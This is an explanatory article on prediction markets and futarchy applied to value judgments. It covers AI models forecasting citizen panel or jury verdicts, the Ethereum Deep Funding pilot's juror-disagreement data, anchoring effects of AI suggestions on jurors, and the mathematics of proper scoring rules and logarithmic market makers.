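# Using market mechanisms to select AI judgments on questions of value

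## Prediction markets, futarchy and the proposal to bet on value judgments

A prediction market is a market in contracts whose payout depends on a later outcome. People have run such markets on elections, printer sales and horse races, and the outcome is nearly always a fact that anybody can look up afterwards. Since about 2015, a few economists and computer scientists have proposed markets in which traders bet instead on what a group of people will later say about a question of value, such as whether a post deserved deletion or how much credit a piece of work should get. In the newest versions, the traders are AI models, and the organiser adopts the answers of the models that predict the group best. Proponents hope to get careful human judgment on thousands of questions while paying for it on only a few.

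The simplest contract pays one dollar if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Suppose a contract on a bill passing by June trades at 60 cents. A trader who puts the chance at 70 percent will buy, because she expects to collect 70 cents for every 60 she spends. Her buying pushes the price up, while traders who think the chance is lower than 60 percent sell and push it down. Once nobody with money to spare expects to profit from buying or selling, an outsider can read a price of 60 cents as a forecast of roughly a 60 percent chance.

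People can benefit from a prediction market without betting in it. In *From Prediction Markets to Info Finance* (2024), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, recalls paying little attention to the protests after Venezuela's election that July until he saw that bettors had put over $100,000 into a market giving President Maduro a 23 percent chance of being overthrown. Maduro stayed in power, but Buterin had learned from the price that this attempt to remove him was more serious than earlier ones.

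In a conditional market, trades stand only if a stated condition comes true. Otherwise, everyone gets their money back. For example, a contract might pay a dollar if unemployment falls next year, with all trades cancelled unless a particular bill passes. Its price estimates the chance that unemployment will fall, given that the bill passes. A second market with the opposite condition estimates the chance given that the bill doesn't pass, so the two prices can be compared. A decision market is a set of conditional markets, one for each option, whose prices somebody uses to choose among the options.

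*An Introduction to Futarchy* (Buterin, 2014) gives the example of a government deciding whether to bail out its banks. The government creates two assets, each paying one dollar for every trillion dollars of GDP ten years from now. Trades in the first asset count only if the bailout goes ahead, and trades in the second count only if it doesn't. Over two weeks of trading, the bailout asset averages $24.94 and the no-bailout asset $26.20, so traders expect the economy to be larger without the bailout. The government therefore lets the banks fail and reverses every trade in the bailout asset. The no-bailout asset pays its holders ten years later.

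Refunds are one way to get a conditional estimate. Buterin's 2024 essay describes another, in which people bet on which option will be chosen and also on a contract that pays the outcome measure if option A is chosen and zero otherwise, with a matching contract for option B. Dividing the price of A's outcome contract by the price of the bet that A is chosen gives the estimate of the measure under A. For example, if the measure runs from zero to one, the bet on A trades at 40 cents and A's outcome contract trades at 24 cents, then the implied estimate is 24/40, or 0.60.

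### Voting on values, betting on beliefs

The economist Robin Hanson proposed a form of government based on decision markets and named it futarchy. In *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?* (Hanson, 2013), he examines three scenarios and thirty-three design issues before settling on a specific design. He recounts on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that he made the paper public in 2000, thirteen years before its formal publication.

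Hanson complains that existing governments keep adopting policies that informed people already knew were bad. In *Futarchy*, his short manifesto for the idea, he argues that putting those people in charge wouldn't fix this, because they might serve themselves and would soon no longer be the relevant experts. He proposes instead that elected representatives define a measure of national welfare and see that it is measured after the fact. The measure could start from GDP and add happiness, inequality, health, leisure and the environment. Speculators would bet on what its value will be if a proposed policy is adopted and if it is not. A proposal would become law when the market estimate of expected welfare is clearly higher with it than without it.

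The case for trusting speculators with this rests on their track record and their incentives. According to Hanson, racetrack odds improve on the experts' picks, orange juice futures improve on government weather forecasts, and internal markets at Hewlett-Packard beat the company's official forecasts of printer sales. Speculators can also profit by correcting a biased price, while people who overrate their own knowledge lose their stakes and eventually stop betting.

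Futarchy does not use markets to choose goals. In an interview on the podcast Clearer Thinking, Hanson described democracy as two systems in one, the first for aggregating values and the second for aggregating information. He thinks the second works badly and wants to replace it while leaving the first alone, hence the slogan "vote on values, but bet on beliefs." Critics doubt that values and beliefs can be separated so cleanly, and this dispute matters even more when people bet on the values themselves.

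### Betting on the values too

In futarchy, people vote on values before trading begins. Traders then forecast a number, and a statistics office can settle the bets. A market on value judgments has no such number. Its contract might pay a dollar if a panel of citizens says, six months from now, that a platform was wrong to delete a certain post. The panel's verdict settles the bet, so the vote on values comes at the end of the process instead of the start, and it is taken by a small group reviewing a sample of cases instead of by an electorate.

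Strictly speaking, this is still a bet on a fact, namely how the panel will vote. A trader who predicts the vote correctly gets paid, as in an election market. The novelty is in how the organiser uses the price. When a candidate trades at 80 cents, readers conclude that the candidate will probably win, not that the candidate deserves to. But when "the panel will call this deletion wrong" trades at 80 cents, the platform restores the post, just as it would if it had learned that the deletion *was* wrong.

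Buterin, as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Info Finance* (2024), advises designers of such markets to "start from a fact that you want to know" and then build a market to elicit it from the participants. This is difficult for a question of value because no statistics office can certify the answer. The designer instead uses what the panel says, which somebody can certify, and the market can be no better than that substitute.

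Buterin calls his version distilled human judgment, after the machine learning technique of distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a large one. Here a prediction market imitates a human process that a community trusts but finds too expensive to use often. In the 2024 essay, which credits the idea to Hanson, the community opens a market for each decision on what the process would conclude, and adds a little money so that traders have something to win. In 99.99 percent of cases the community never runs the process. It might refund the trades, pay everybody nothing, or treat whichever answer the average price is closer to as the truth. It runs the process in the remaining 0.01 percent, chosen at random or by trading volume, and the bets pay out on the result. Traders who predicted the result well make money from those who didn't, and over time prices should come to resemble what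 the process would have concluded.

A market on a decision about one post might hold only ten dollars, and no skilled human will spend an afternoon on research for a share of that. A model can do the work for much less, so Buterin expects models to make millions of tiny markets informative, even though those markets would otherwise attract nobody.

In February 2025 he put open competition among AI models at the centre of the scheme. The organiser poses many questions, and anyone may enter a model to answer all of them. A jury answers only a few, and its answers determine which models' answers are used for the rest. As long as entrants can't tell which questions the jury will answer, they have to try to do well on all of them. Deep Funding, an Ethereum pilot, uses this plan to divide grants among about 4,300 software repositories. The organisers score each entry against the jurors' ratings,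 with no trading or prices, so the pilot is more a forecasting contest than a market. Contests and markets are related, though, because the same formulas can be used to pay contest entrants or market traders.

Buterin has called the idea of AI becoming the government dystopian. According to Traders Union's *Vitalik Buterin Outlines AI Vision for Decentralized Governance*, he thinks it yields "slop" while AI is weak and becomes "doom-maximizing" once AI is strong. He proposes separating the work from the authority to judge it. In the 2024 essay, the market is the engine and some trusted mechanism outside finance is the steering wheel. ForkLog's *Vitalik Buterin Proposes Merging DAOs and Prediction Markets to Support Creators* (2026) reports that he made this split a general rule in early 2026. One layer, open to anyone, carries out decisions, and its participants profit from good calls and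 lose money on bad ones. A second layer sets preferences and judges the first. Its members should vote anonymously, and nobody should be able to buy a seat, because a buyer with enough money could otherwise take control of the layer.

An open contest removes a single point of control, because the company behind one model can't quietly bias every decision if a rival can enter and replace it. But the rival replaces the biased model only if the jury's answers expose the bias, so a model isn't penalized for a bias that the jurors share.

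### Earlier versions

The proposal's components predate its name. In *Applications of Security Deposits and Prediction Markets You Might Not Have Thought About*, Buterin (2015) imagined a version of the discussion site Reddit on which every upvote or downvote is a bet. A comment's author must place the first bet, that the comment is good. For 99 percent of comments, the price only determines how prominently the site displays them. The other 1 percent go to a "meta-moderation panel", whose verdict settles the bets.

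A year later Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, reached a similar design by a different route. His *Crowdsourcing Moderation Without Sacrificing Quality* (2016) proposed that a trusted moderator rule on a limited number of comments and that a machine-learning model use users' votes to predict the moderator's rulings on the others. Within a week, Wei Dai's *Combining Prediction Technologies to Help Moderate Discussions* (2016) compared the two schemes and suggested a hybrid in which the model posts opening odds, people bet against it where they think it is wrong, and moderators review the comments with the most disagreement. Christiano simplified the hybrid in his reply, pointing out that algorithms can trade too, so the model needs no special position, and that his own proposal was a special case of Buterin's. Later designs also treat the AI model as one trader among others.

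*How to Fund Prestige Science* (Hanson 2018) applies the idea to scientific reputation. Each paper would have a small chance of being selected for review in, say, thirty years. Historians would study what the selected papers contributed and rank them against their contemporaries, and contracts on those papers would pay according to rank. Journals and funders could consult the prices in the meantime. To check the historians, Hanson proposed that a second group judge them after another thirty years, with markets today on how far the two groups will agree.

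Ozzie Gooen, who works on forecasting, had described the general pattern one day before Hanson's post and called it prediction-augmented evaluation. He gives the example of a respected reviewer who can't keep up with the flow of research papers. Forecasters predict her score for every paper, and she reviews perhaps a tenth of them. Because the forecasters cover every paper, she can spend forty hours on a review instead of four. The pattern is attractive partly because the human judgments it relies on can be much better than would be practical if people had to judge every case.

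*Prediction Markets for Content Curation DAOs* (Buterin, 2018) has users bet on the rulings of a moderator called Doug, who sees fewer than one post in ten thousand. (A DAO, or decentralized autonomous organisation, is an online body that runs its votes and funds through software on a blockchain.) The essay recommends the scheme for posts that are unambiguously spam, scams or otherwise malicious. It warns against replacing ordinary voting on more subjective questions, where Buterin thought it important that votes measure what the community thinks, not what it expects a moderator to think. By 2024 he was suggesting markets on how DAO members would vote and on how much credit one project owes another, which are subjective questions to which his 2018 warning applies.

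### A platform, three models and nine citizens

Suppose a social media platform has 1,000 disputed moderation cases. In one, it deleted a post that called a mayor a parasite, and the post's author has appealed. For each case, three AI models, X, Y and Z, estimate the chance that a panel of nine citizens would say the post should have stayed up. For the parasite post, X's estimate is 80 percent, Y's is 55 and Z's is 30. If the models trade, X buys the contract and Z sells it, and the price ends up between their estimates, perhaps at 65 cents.

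The platform can't leave a thousand people waiting, so it acts on the price and restores the post. Six months later the panel rules on 50 cases drawn at random. Each case had a 5 percent chance of selection, and none of the models could predict which ones would be chosen. Say the parasite post is among them and the panel votes six to three that it should have stayed. X gains and Z loses. After 50 such rulings the platform has a record of which model predicts the panel best, and it can rely on that model for the 950 cases the panel didn't review.

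In a second version, the platform has to choose between two rules. Rule A leaves insults against public officials up unless they contain a threat, and rule B takes them down on complaint. The platform opens a conditional market for each rule, with a contract that pays a dollar if the panel calls the rule acceptable a year after its adoption. The contract on rule A trades at 70 cents and the one on rule B at 62, so the platform adopts A. The market on B is void, its traders get their money back, and nobody finds out whether the panel would have called B acceptable after a year. Which contract the panel settles now depends on the prices, rather than on a random draw as it did with the thousand cases, so a trader who can move the prices can influence which bets count.

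Such a market rewards accurate predictions of the panel's rulings, however the AI arrives at them. Suppose X weighs the merits of each case, such as the harm the post might do and the public's interest in criticising a mayor. Y has only studied old panel rulings, and has learned that panels are more lenient when the case file quotes an apology from the author. If panels really do lean that way, Y will earn more than X on those cases. The citizens may have good reason to give weight to an apology, in which case Y has learned something about human values that X missed. But if the apology sways them only because it is at the top of the file, Y has just learned to predict how nine people will respond to a badly arranged document. Y earns the same either way, so the platform would have to examine the panel to find out which explanation is right.

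## What a panel verdict measures and how noisy it is

The contract on the parasite post pays a dollar if at least five of the nine citizens vote that the post should have stayed up, even if they skimmed the file or misunderstood the question. Whether that is a defect depends on whether the question had a right answer.

### Evidence of the answer, or the answer itself

On one view, the post either deserved deletion or it didn't, and the nine votes are evidence about which. Yeung, Lesaege and Mehta formalize this view in *Deep Funding*, their design for a version of the Ethereum pilot with trading. They write w for the share of credit a project truly deserves, which they accept nobody can measure in practice, and ŵ for the jurors' estimate of it. Their token pays ŵ. If the jurors' estimates average w + b, where b is the jurors' bias, a perfectly informed trader buys or sells until the price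 is w + b. For example, if a famous project deserves 10 percent of the credit, and jurors tend to give famous projects 3 points too many, its token trades at 13 percent.

The proposed remedy is to keep the jurors' identities secret. Traders who can't tell which way the jury leans should trade towards w, and the market would then work as a "denoisifier" of the jurors' scores. The argument is sound for noise, because a trader predicting an erratic jury does best to predict its average. It is weaker for bias, because secrecy hides the quirks of particular jurors, but past verdicts still reveal any leaning that most possible jurors share.

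Contestants in the pilot's 2026 round looked for such leanings. In *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding*, Anas reports that using measures of a project's popularity made his predictions worse, and infers that the jury values architectural importance more. The jury may well be right to do so, but like model Y with its apologies, he gains from adjusting his predictions to the jury's preference either way.

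On the other view, the vote is what makes the answer right, just as a film wins a festival's prize because the jury votes for it. If a community has agreed to let nine citizens decide its moderation disputes, their vote is the answer, and a market that forecasts the vote is forecasting what the community wanted to know. On this view there is no w, and therefore no b. The view suits questions on which people differ in what they care about rather than in what they know. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) discusses both views as they apply to people who label training data. Labellers who disagree may be giving noisy reports of one truth, or they may hold different but equally legitimate views.

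Nine other citizens might have voted the other way, so if the vote settles the matter, the merits of a post depend on who was drawn for the panel. Few people would accept that. The natural fix is to say that the wider public's view settles the matter and that the panel is a sample of the public. The panel can then be wrong, but only through an unlucky sample, which is less likely with a larger panel.

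Yeung and colleagues' design mixes the two views. The price is supposed to be a better estimate than the jury's score, but if a jury has ruled, its score can override the price when the money is divided. If the jury's score is just a noisy measurement, this discards the better estimate. The override makes sense only if the jury has an authority that traders lack.

### What each form of verdict pays for

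With a majority verdict, the price estimates the chance that at least five of nine panelists will vote yes, which differs from the share of people who agree. If 60 percent of the public would restore the post, a random panel of nine will vote to restore it 73 percent of the time, and well-informed traders will bring the price to 73 cents. If 90 percent would restore it, the price will be above 99 cents. A platform that reads the price as the level of public support will overstate that support in both cases.

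The majority rule also treats a 5-4 vote the same as a 9-0 vote. If the panel votes 5-4 to restore, a model that predicted a close split, and so put the chance of restoration at about 60 percent, earns less on that case than an overconfident rival that put it near 100 percent. The rival will lose money on other cases, but the settlement records don't show how close this vote was.

To learn how the panel splits, the platform can pay a ninth of a dollar for each yes vote. A 5-4 verdict for yes then pays 56 cents and a unanimous yes pays a dollar, so a model has to predict the share of panelists who vote yes. The platform can also choose its own threshold and restore a post only if the price passes, say, 60 cents. A price of 50 cents is still ambiguous, because traders may expect either a close split or a unanimous verdict whose direction they can't predict. Ten contracts, one for each possible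 number of yes votes from zero to nine, would distinguish these cases.

Even then, somebody must decide what makes a good prediction of a split. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) scores models on the share of raters they predict will say yes. In its example, the true shares on two items are 33 and 40 percent. A model that predicts 40 and 33 misses by 14 points in total. A model that predicts 15 and 40 misses by 18, but it correctly identifies the second item as more divisive. The study measures both the size of the error and the ability to tell which items are more divisive. An organiser who pays for only one of these will get models that are good at that one.

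Mean scores lose information in a different way, by hiding how much panelists disagree. Nine citizens who all rate a decision 4 out of 7 produce the same mean as a panel with four 1s, four 7s and one 4. A model that predicts the mean earns the same in both cases.

Deep Funding jurors say which of two projects is more valuable to Ethereum and by how many times. The organisers turn these ratios into a single weight per project, using a method described in Umer Farooq's entry in *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding*. If a juror says that A is worth five times B, then the logarithm of A's weight should exceed the logarithm of B's by log 5. No set of weights satisfies hundreds of such answers at once, so the organisers choose the weights with the smallest total misfit. They measure misfit with Huber loss, which grows with the square of small errors but only in proportion to large ones, so that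 one extreme answer has less influence. They then scale the weights to add up to one, and score each contestant by the sum of the absolute differences between the contestant's weights and theirs.

A contestant is therefore predicting the output of a fitting formula. David Gasquez, who has competed in the project, lists the choice of formula among its open problems in his notes, *Deep Funding*, and says it has a very large effect on what both contestants and projects receive. Under Huber loss, the repository that holds Ethereum's improvement proposals got 30 percent of the weight, which jurors themselves didn't find reasonable.

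### How much the Deep Funding jurors disagreed

The pilot's first phase collected about 650 comparisons from 45 jurors over roughly nine months. Allan Niemerg, who later took over collecting the jury data, reviews them in *Lessons from Building Verdict*. Jurors disagreed about which of two projects should rank higher 40 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from coin tosses.

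Jurors did worse at judging the size of the gap. The median juror's ratio was 5, but the median ratio between projects is only 1.8 in the weights that best fit all the comparisons. One juror rated Solidity, the main programming language for Ethereum, 999 times more valuable than Remix, a tool for writing programs in it. Once Niemerg had reconciled that answer with the rest, Solidity received about a quarter of all the funding. The app didn't show jurors the consequences of their answers, so nobody knows whether this juror meant it.

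Jurors agreed more often when the projects they compared varied more in importance. In *deepfunding jury analysis*, the blogger kronosapiens (2025) examined 611 votes from the trial, looking at pairs of projects that exactly two jurors had judged. The two jurors agreed 63 percent of the time on Ethereum's core projects, which are all important, and 89 percent of the time on a list that ran from critical libraries to minor scripting utilities. These figures come from 60 and 28 pairs, so the rate for the core projects could plausibly be anywhere from about 51 to 75 percent. Jurors who thought longer about the core projects did not reach noticeably different answers, and kronosapiens suggests asking for more and faster decisions. But jurors chose their own pace, and the recorded times include typing, so this is weak evidence that haste does no harm.

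In *Model Submissions for Ethereum Deep Funding*, Gasquez looked at the 407 comparisons that contestants in a 2025 contest could train on. He found no juror who ranked A over B, B over C and then C over A. But jurors did contradict themselves about size. A juror might call A three times as good as B and B twice as good as C, which implies that A is six times as good as C, and then call A only twice as good as C. One juror used such extreme ratios that removing that person's 17 answers changed the projects' scores by an average of 34 percent, while removing any other juror changed them by less than 6 percent.

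This pattern is a good reason to ask jurors only which project is better. They are consistent about order, and most of the noise comes from the multipliers. Dropping the multipliers loses some information about how far apart two projects are, but the jurors weren't supplying that information reliably.

### The ceiling on prediction

Disagreement among jurors limits how well any model can predict a panel's verdicts. Suppose each pair of projects has a majority view, meaning the answer most possible jurors would give, and each juror independently agrees with it with probability p. Two jurors then disagree with probability 2p(1−p). If they disagree 40 percent of the time, p is about 0.72. A panel of nine such jurors reaches the majority view about 93 percent of the time, so a model that always bet on the majority view would still lose about 7 bets in 100.

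Few of the pilot's pairs had close to nine jurors. In Gasquez's data, 78.5 percent of the pairs had only one juror, and the ceiling for a single juror is 72 percent. Fitting all the comparisons together helps, because A's results against C and D are evidence about how A compares with B, but it doesn't make up for having one juror instead of nine.

Noise of this sort shrinks the gap between a good model's score and a bad one's without favouring the bad one, so the organiser needs more verdicts to detect the gap. Suppose one model matches the majority view on 90 percent of cases, another matches it on 85 percent, and they make their mistakes independently. The table gives the number of cases an organiser needs before the expected gap in their scores is twice its standard error. With flawless verdicts, that number would be about 350.

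| Jurors per case | Verdict matches majority view | Cases needed | Total votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72% | about 1,760 | about 1,760 |
| 3 | 81% | about 890 | about 2,700 |
| 9 | 93% | about 480 | about 4,300 |

The platform with 50 rulings from a panel of nine has far too few to tell these two models apart. The table also shows that if the aim is only to find the better model, using one juror on each of many cases takes far fewer votes than using nine on each of a few. A platform that will enforce the verdict on the case itself has a separate reason to use nine.

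All of this assumes that p is the same for every case, which can't be true. The same overall disagreement rate of 40 percent could also come from a set where everyone agrees on 20 percent of pairs and opinion is split exactly in half on the other 80 percent. The split pairs have no majority view to find, so even the best possible model would match the verdict only 60 percent of the time overall.

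Jurors may also influence one another. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), 188 three-judge panels heard a debate and then deliberated until they agreed. Accuracy rose from 88.8 to 92.6 percent after the debate, then fell to 81.9 percent after the deliberation. No panel changed a wrong answer to a right one while deliberating. The judges were probably AI models, so the size of the fall may not apply to nine citizens. But a panel that must reach consensus gives the organiser one joint answer, so the arithmetic for nine independent votes does not apply.

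Lasting factions are a bigger problem for the calculation. Suppose that 72 percent of possible jurors belong to a camp that always favours free expression and 28 percent to a camp that always favours civility. Two jurors drawn at random still disagree 40 percent of the time, but neither is making a mistake. If the organiser draws a new panel for each case, the smaller camp wins a majority of seats, and therefore the case, about 7 percent of the time. If one standing panel hears all 50 cases, there is a 7 percent chance that the smaller camp decides every one, and the models that best predict the panel's verdicts will then apply that camp's views to the other 950 cases. Under either arrangement the larger camp nearly always gets its way, and it is odd to call this noise removal when the outvoted jurors made no mistake.

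The choice of panel members also affects verdicts in practice. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a paper on disagreement in data labelling, cites work in which changing the make-up of a jury changed 14 percent of its decisions on whether comments were toxic. In *Distributed Peer Review*, Stafford reports an "irreducible level of disagreement" among people who score grant proposals, and suspects that reviewers are doing different things. Adding reviewers averages out their random mistakes but doesn't make them agree on what merit is.

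In *TASTE*, Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) tried to test whether disagreement comes from factions or from noise. They had two groups of five professional designers rank pictures from four image generators on nine criteria. The five designers in a group split 3-2 on 46.6 percent of pairs; random votes would do so on 62.5 percent. On average, a designer sided with the group's majority 74.1 percent of the time. A predictor that guessed on the 3-2 splits and got every other pair right would be 76.7 percent accurate, and the team treats any accuracy above 78 percent as a sign of error. A small model trained on the designers' choices reached 61.1 percent.

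To look for factions, the team counted cycles, in which a majority prefers picture A to B, B to C and C to A. Random rankings produce a cycle in about 21 percent of cases. Several camps with clashing tastes should produce more, and a weak shared taste with individual noise should produce fewer. The rate was below 21 percent for all nine criteria, clearly so for four, and the team concludes that the designers had no factions. However, the test would miss a stable majority camp, which is what an organiser of value judgments would worry about. If three designers share one fixed ranking and two share another, the three win every vote and no cycle appears. Tracking how often each pair of jurors agrees across many cases would work better.

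Mean scores have a similar ceiling. *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) has people rate how safe places look in photographs. Two people rating the same photograph differ by 1.17 points on average, and the reliability of one rating, r, is only 0.138 on a scale from 0 to 1. The mean of k ratings has reliability kr/(1 + (k−1)r), and the square root of that reliability is the highest correlation any model's predictions can have with the mean. The ceiling is about 0.74 at the study's 7.4 ratings per photograph and would be 0.91 with 30. The study's model reached 0.262, so most of its shortfall from a perfect correlation came from the model rather than from noise in the ratings.

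### When AI helps the jurors

Jurors who know little about a case want help, and an AI model is the cheapest source of it. For the pilot's next round, Niemerg built an app, Verdict, that shows AI-written summaries beside each pair of projects. It also shows a suggestion from a model called Nalla-1, which picks a winner, gives a ratio and explains why. Niemerg meant the suggestion as an anchor that jurors could disagree with. Jurors praised the summaries more than any other feature.

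Niemerg based both kinds of help on project weights that Gasquez had produced. The prompt for each summary included the project's rank in those weights, with examples of how the language should vary by rank, so even the summaries hinted at an answer. The prompt for each suggestion included the answer that the weights implied and an instruction to disagree with it less than 10 percent of the time. The reasons jurors read were therefore usually written to support an answer the model had already been given.

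Verdict went further when it asked maintainers, who look after a project, to divide credit among its dependencies, the other software it relies on. It gave them a table already filled in with AI-generated weights, so a maintainer who would once have faced a list of 70 dependencies now corrected perhaps four to seven entries. The organisers also used the AI's numbers to set the opening prices in their markets on these weights. According to *Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round*, a model builder's profit in that round depended on moving the price closer to the evaluators' data. The market and the people who would settle it therefore both started from the AI's numbers.

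Some contestants built their predictions on the AI's pre-filled weights. Anas expected most jurors to edit only a few values, so he treated those weights as "the strongest prior", his best guess before looking at anything else. Blending in eight public signals cut his error by 12 percent. Another contestant in the same thread trained a model to predict only the difference between the AI's weights and the jurors' final ones. A dependency's rank in the AI's list accounted for 60 percent of the total importance of that model's inputs.

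The maintainers did change the AI's numbers. On the three projects whose final weights the organisers published, the AI's numbers had a total absolute error of 1.037, which means maintainers moved about a sixth of each project's credit on average. But Niemerg reports no comparison group that filled in a blank table, so nobody can say how much more credit the maintainers would have moved if they hadn't seen the AI's numbers.

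In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) asked 410 people to tag quotations from community discussions with themes, five people to a quotation. A comparison group worked without AI suggestions. In that group, a majority of the five endorsed 40 percent of the tags that GPT-4 would have suggested. Among people who could see the suggestions, a majority endorsed 81 to 87 percent. All five endorsed 8 percent without help and 38 percent when the interface had highlighted the suggestions in advance. The suggestions didn't save time, but people who saw them felt more confident in their answers.

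Schroeder and colleagues then graded GPT-4 against the human majority, as an organiser settling bets would. On a standard accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1, the same model scored 0.47 against the unassisted majority and 0.79 against the assisted one. Rival models can also benefit if they resemble the assistant. A Llama model scored 0.44 against unassisted people and 0.62 against GPT-4's own tags. The participants were crowdworkers tagging themes, and maintainers who know their own code may be harder to sway.

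People shift their answers on moral questions too. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) adapts Solomon Asch's experiments, in which people went along with a group that gave plainly wrong answers. In the adapted version, 165 participants saw moral dilemmas together with responses that contradicted accepted norms. An AI that explained its choices swayed them about as much as a human majority did.

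Being moved by advice isn't always a fault, though. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) asked 1,500 people to choose what to do in a range of economic and social problems, and let some of them discuss the choice with a chatbot first. The chatbot favoured arguments for whatever the person already leaned towards. Even so, talking to it brought people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together, and the effect was not significantly different on moral problems. Where a problem had a correct answer, people who used the chatbot also got closer to it, which suggests they picked up useful information.

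On a question of value, an organiser has no correct answer to check the verdict against and can see only that the jurors converged. If AI advice cut disagreement between jurors from 40 to 20 percent, the earlier formula would give p = 0.89 and an accuracy above 99 percent for a nine-person panel. But the jurors might agree more because they learned something relevant, or only because all nine listened to the same adviser.

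Showing jurors several AI advisers may weaken the pull. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), people received predictions from three AI models, and a single dissenting model partly relieved the pressure to conform but didn't reliably make their decisions more accurate. Niemerg asked earlier contestants to contribute rival models to Verdict, but none had done so when he wrote. It would be cleaner to pick some jurors at random, give them no AI help, and settle the contracts on their votes alone. That would require a larger pool of jurors, and after about three months roughly 20 had completed Verdict's whole process.

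## How models are paid for predicting the verdict

Suppose the platform wants each model's real estimate of how the panel will vote on the parasite post. If it pays a dollar times the probability the model gave to the panel's eventual decision, a model earns the most on average by rounding its estimate to 0 or 100 percent. X puts the chance of restoration at 80 percent. If it reports 80 percent, it gets 80 cents if the panel restores the post and 20 cents if it doesn't, or 68 cents on average. If it reports 100 percent, it gets a dollar 80 percent of the time and nothing otherwise, or 80 cents on average. X therefore does better to report 100 percent, and the platform doesn't learn its real estimate.

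### Proper scoring rules

A proper scoring rule is a payment formula under which a forecaster expects to earn the most by reporting their true belief. Here the rule rewards the model for reporting its belief about the vote, not about the merits of the post.

Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, trace such rules to meteorologists of the 1950s. The best known is the quadratic rule, which pays 1 − (r − x)² dollars. Here r is the reported probability, and x is 1 if the panel restores the post and 0 if it doesn't. If the model's real estimate is p, its expected payment is

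p[1 − (1 − r)²] + (1 − p)[1 − r²] = 1 − p(1 − p) − (r − p)²

The model chooses only r, which appears only in the last term on the right. That term is zero when r = p and costs the model money otherwise, so the model earns the most by reporting honestly. A report 10 percentage points away from p costs it a cent on average.

X's expected payment is 84 cents if it honestly reports 80 percent and 80 cents if it reports 100 percent. When the panel votes six to three to restore the post, X receives 96 cents, Y about 80 cents and Z 51 cents.

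The logarithmic rule pays a + b ln(r), where r is now the probability the model gave to the outcome that occurred, and a and b are constants. *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson, 2007) states that, with three or more possible outcomes, this is the only proper rule that ignores how the forecaster spread the remaining probability. This is a drawback if the platform asks for the number of yes votes. If six panelists vote yes, two models that gave six the same probability are paid the same, even if one gave a high probability to seven and the other to zero. The penalty also has no limit, so a model that gives zero probability to the outcome that occurs owes an infinite sum.

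A proper rule also rewards research. Suppose that X would estimate 50 percent without opening the case file, and that reading it would move the estimate to either 80 or 20 percent. Under the quadratic rule, reading the file raises X's expected payment from 75 cents to 84, so X should read it if that costs less than 9 cents. *Proper Scoring Rules from Contracts to Markets* (Wang and Yu, 2026) gives a result on which rule rewards research most when payments must stay between zero and a dollar. In this case, that rule pays a dollar for guessing the right side and nothing for the wrong one. Reading the file is then worth 30 cents, but X would give the same answer whether its estimate was 51 percent or 99.

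The formula also determines which summary of a model's beliefs the organiser gets. Suppose the platform pays models for predicting the share of yes votes, and a model assigns a 60 percent chance to a unanimous yes and a 40 percent chance to a unanimous no. The model should report the mean, 0.6, if the penalty is the squared error, but the median, 1, if it is the absolute error. Deep Funding scores its contestants by absolute differences, so a contestant who is unsure about a project's weight should report something close to the median of the plausible weights, as far as the requirement that all weights sum to one allows. This works against a project with a small chance of deserving a very large share, because that chance raises the mean but hardly changes the median.

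### Paying traders for moving the price

If the platform scores every model separately, three copies of X will each collect 96 cents for the same information. Hanson's market scoring rule pays only for what each trader adds. It works as follows:

1. The organiser posts an opening estimate, say 50 percent.
2. Any trader may replace the current estimate with a new one.
3. After the verdict, each trader receives the score of the new estimate minus the score of the one it replaced.

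A trader can't change the old score, so subtracting it doesn't change which report is best, and an honest report still maximises expected payment. A copy of X that arrives after X and agrees with the price earns nothing.

The table shows three trades on the parasite post under the logarithmic rule, with b set at $100. Y and Z started with lower estimates than X, but they treat X's trade as evidence, so they don't push the price all the way down to 55 or 30 cents.

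| Trade | Panel restores the post | Panel upholds the deletion |
|---|---|---|
| X moves the price from 50 to 80 cents | +$47.00 | −$91.63 |
| Y moves it from 80 to 70 | −$13.35 | +$40.55 |
| Z moves it from 70 to 65 | −$7.41 | +$15.42 |
| All traders together | +$26.24 | −$35.67 |

The organiser's total payment depends only on the opening and closing prices, because the prices in between cancel. A trader therefore gains nothing by splitting one move into several consecutive steps. Frongillo and Waggoner (2017), in *An Axiomatic Study of Scoring Rule Markets*, prove that any mechanism with this property must pay traders the change in some score if honest reports also maximise expected payment. They also find that such a market, for example one that predicts a median, may give traders no way to sell back what they have bought.

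The logarithmic version does work like an ordinary market in shares. This is the LMSR, the logarithmic market scoring rule. Each share pays a dollar if its outcome occurs, and an automated market maker sells shares at prices that depend on how many traders already hold. If qᵢ is the number of shares outstanding in outcome i, the market maker tracks

C(q) = b ln(e^(q₁/b) + … + e^(qₙ/b))

and charges each buyer the increase in C that the purchase causes. The current price of outcome i is

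pᵢ = e^(qᵢ/b) / (e^(q₁/b) + … + e^(qₙ/b))

so the prices always add up to a dollar. To move the price from 50 to 80 cents, X buys 138.63 yes shares for $91.63. If the panel restores the post, they pay $138.63 and X's profit is $47.00, the same as in the table.

The liquidity parameter b sets how far a purchase moves the price. In an example from Wang and Yu, b is 1, and buying one yes share costs 62 cents and raises the price from 50 to 73 cents. With b at 100, the same purchase would raise the price by a quarter of a cent. Chen and Pennock (2010), in *Designing Markets for Prediction*, call the choice of b "more art than science", and it is hardest when there are few traders.

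A larger b also costs the platform more. Before anyone has traded, C equals b ln n, where n is the number of outcomes. *Carroll Mechanisms* (Brown and McCormick, 2026) describes this opening value as both the market maker's subsidy and the most it can lose. With b = $100 and two outcomes, the limit is $69.31, so 1,000 questions cost the platform at most about $69,000. With the same b, a market on the number of yes votes from zero to nine has ten outcomes and a limit of about $230 a question.

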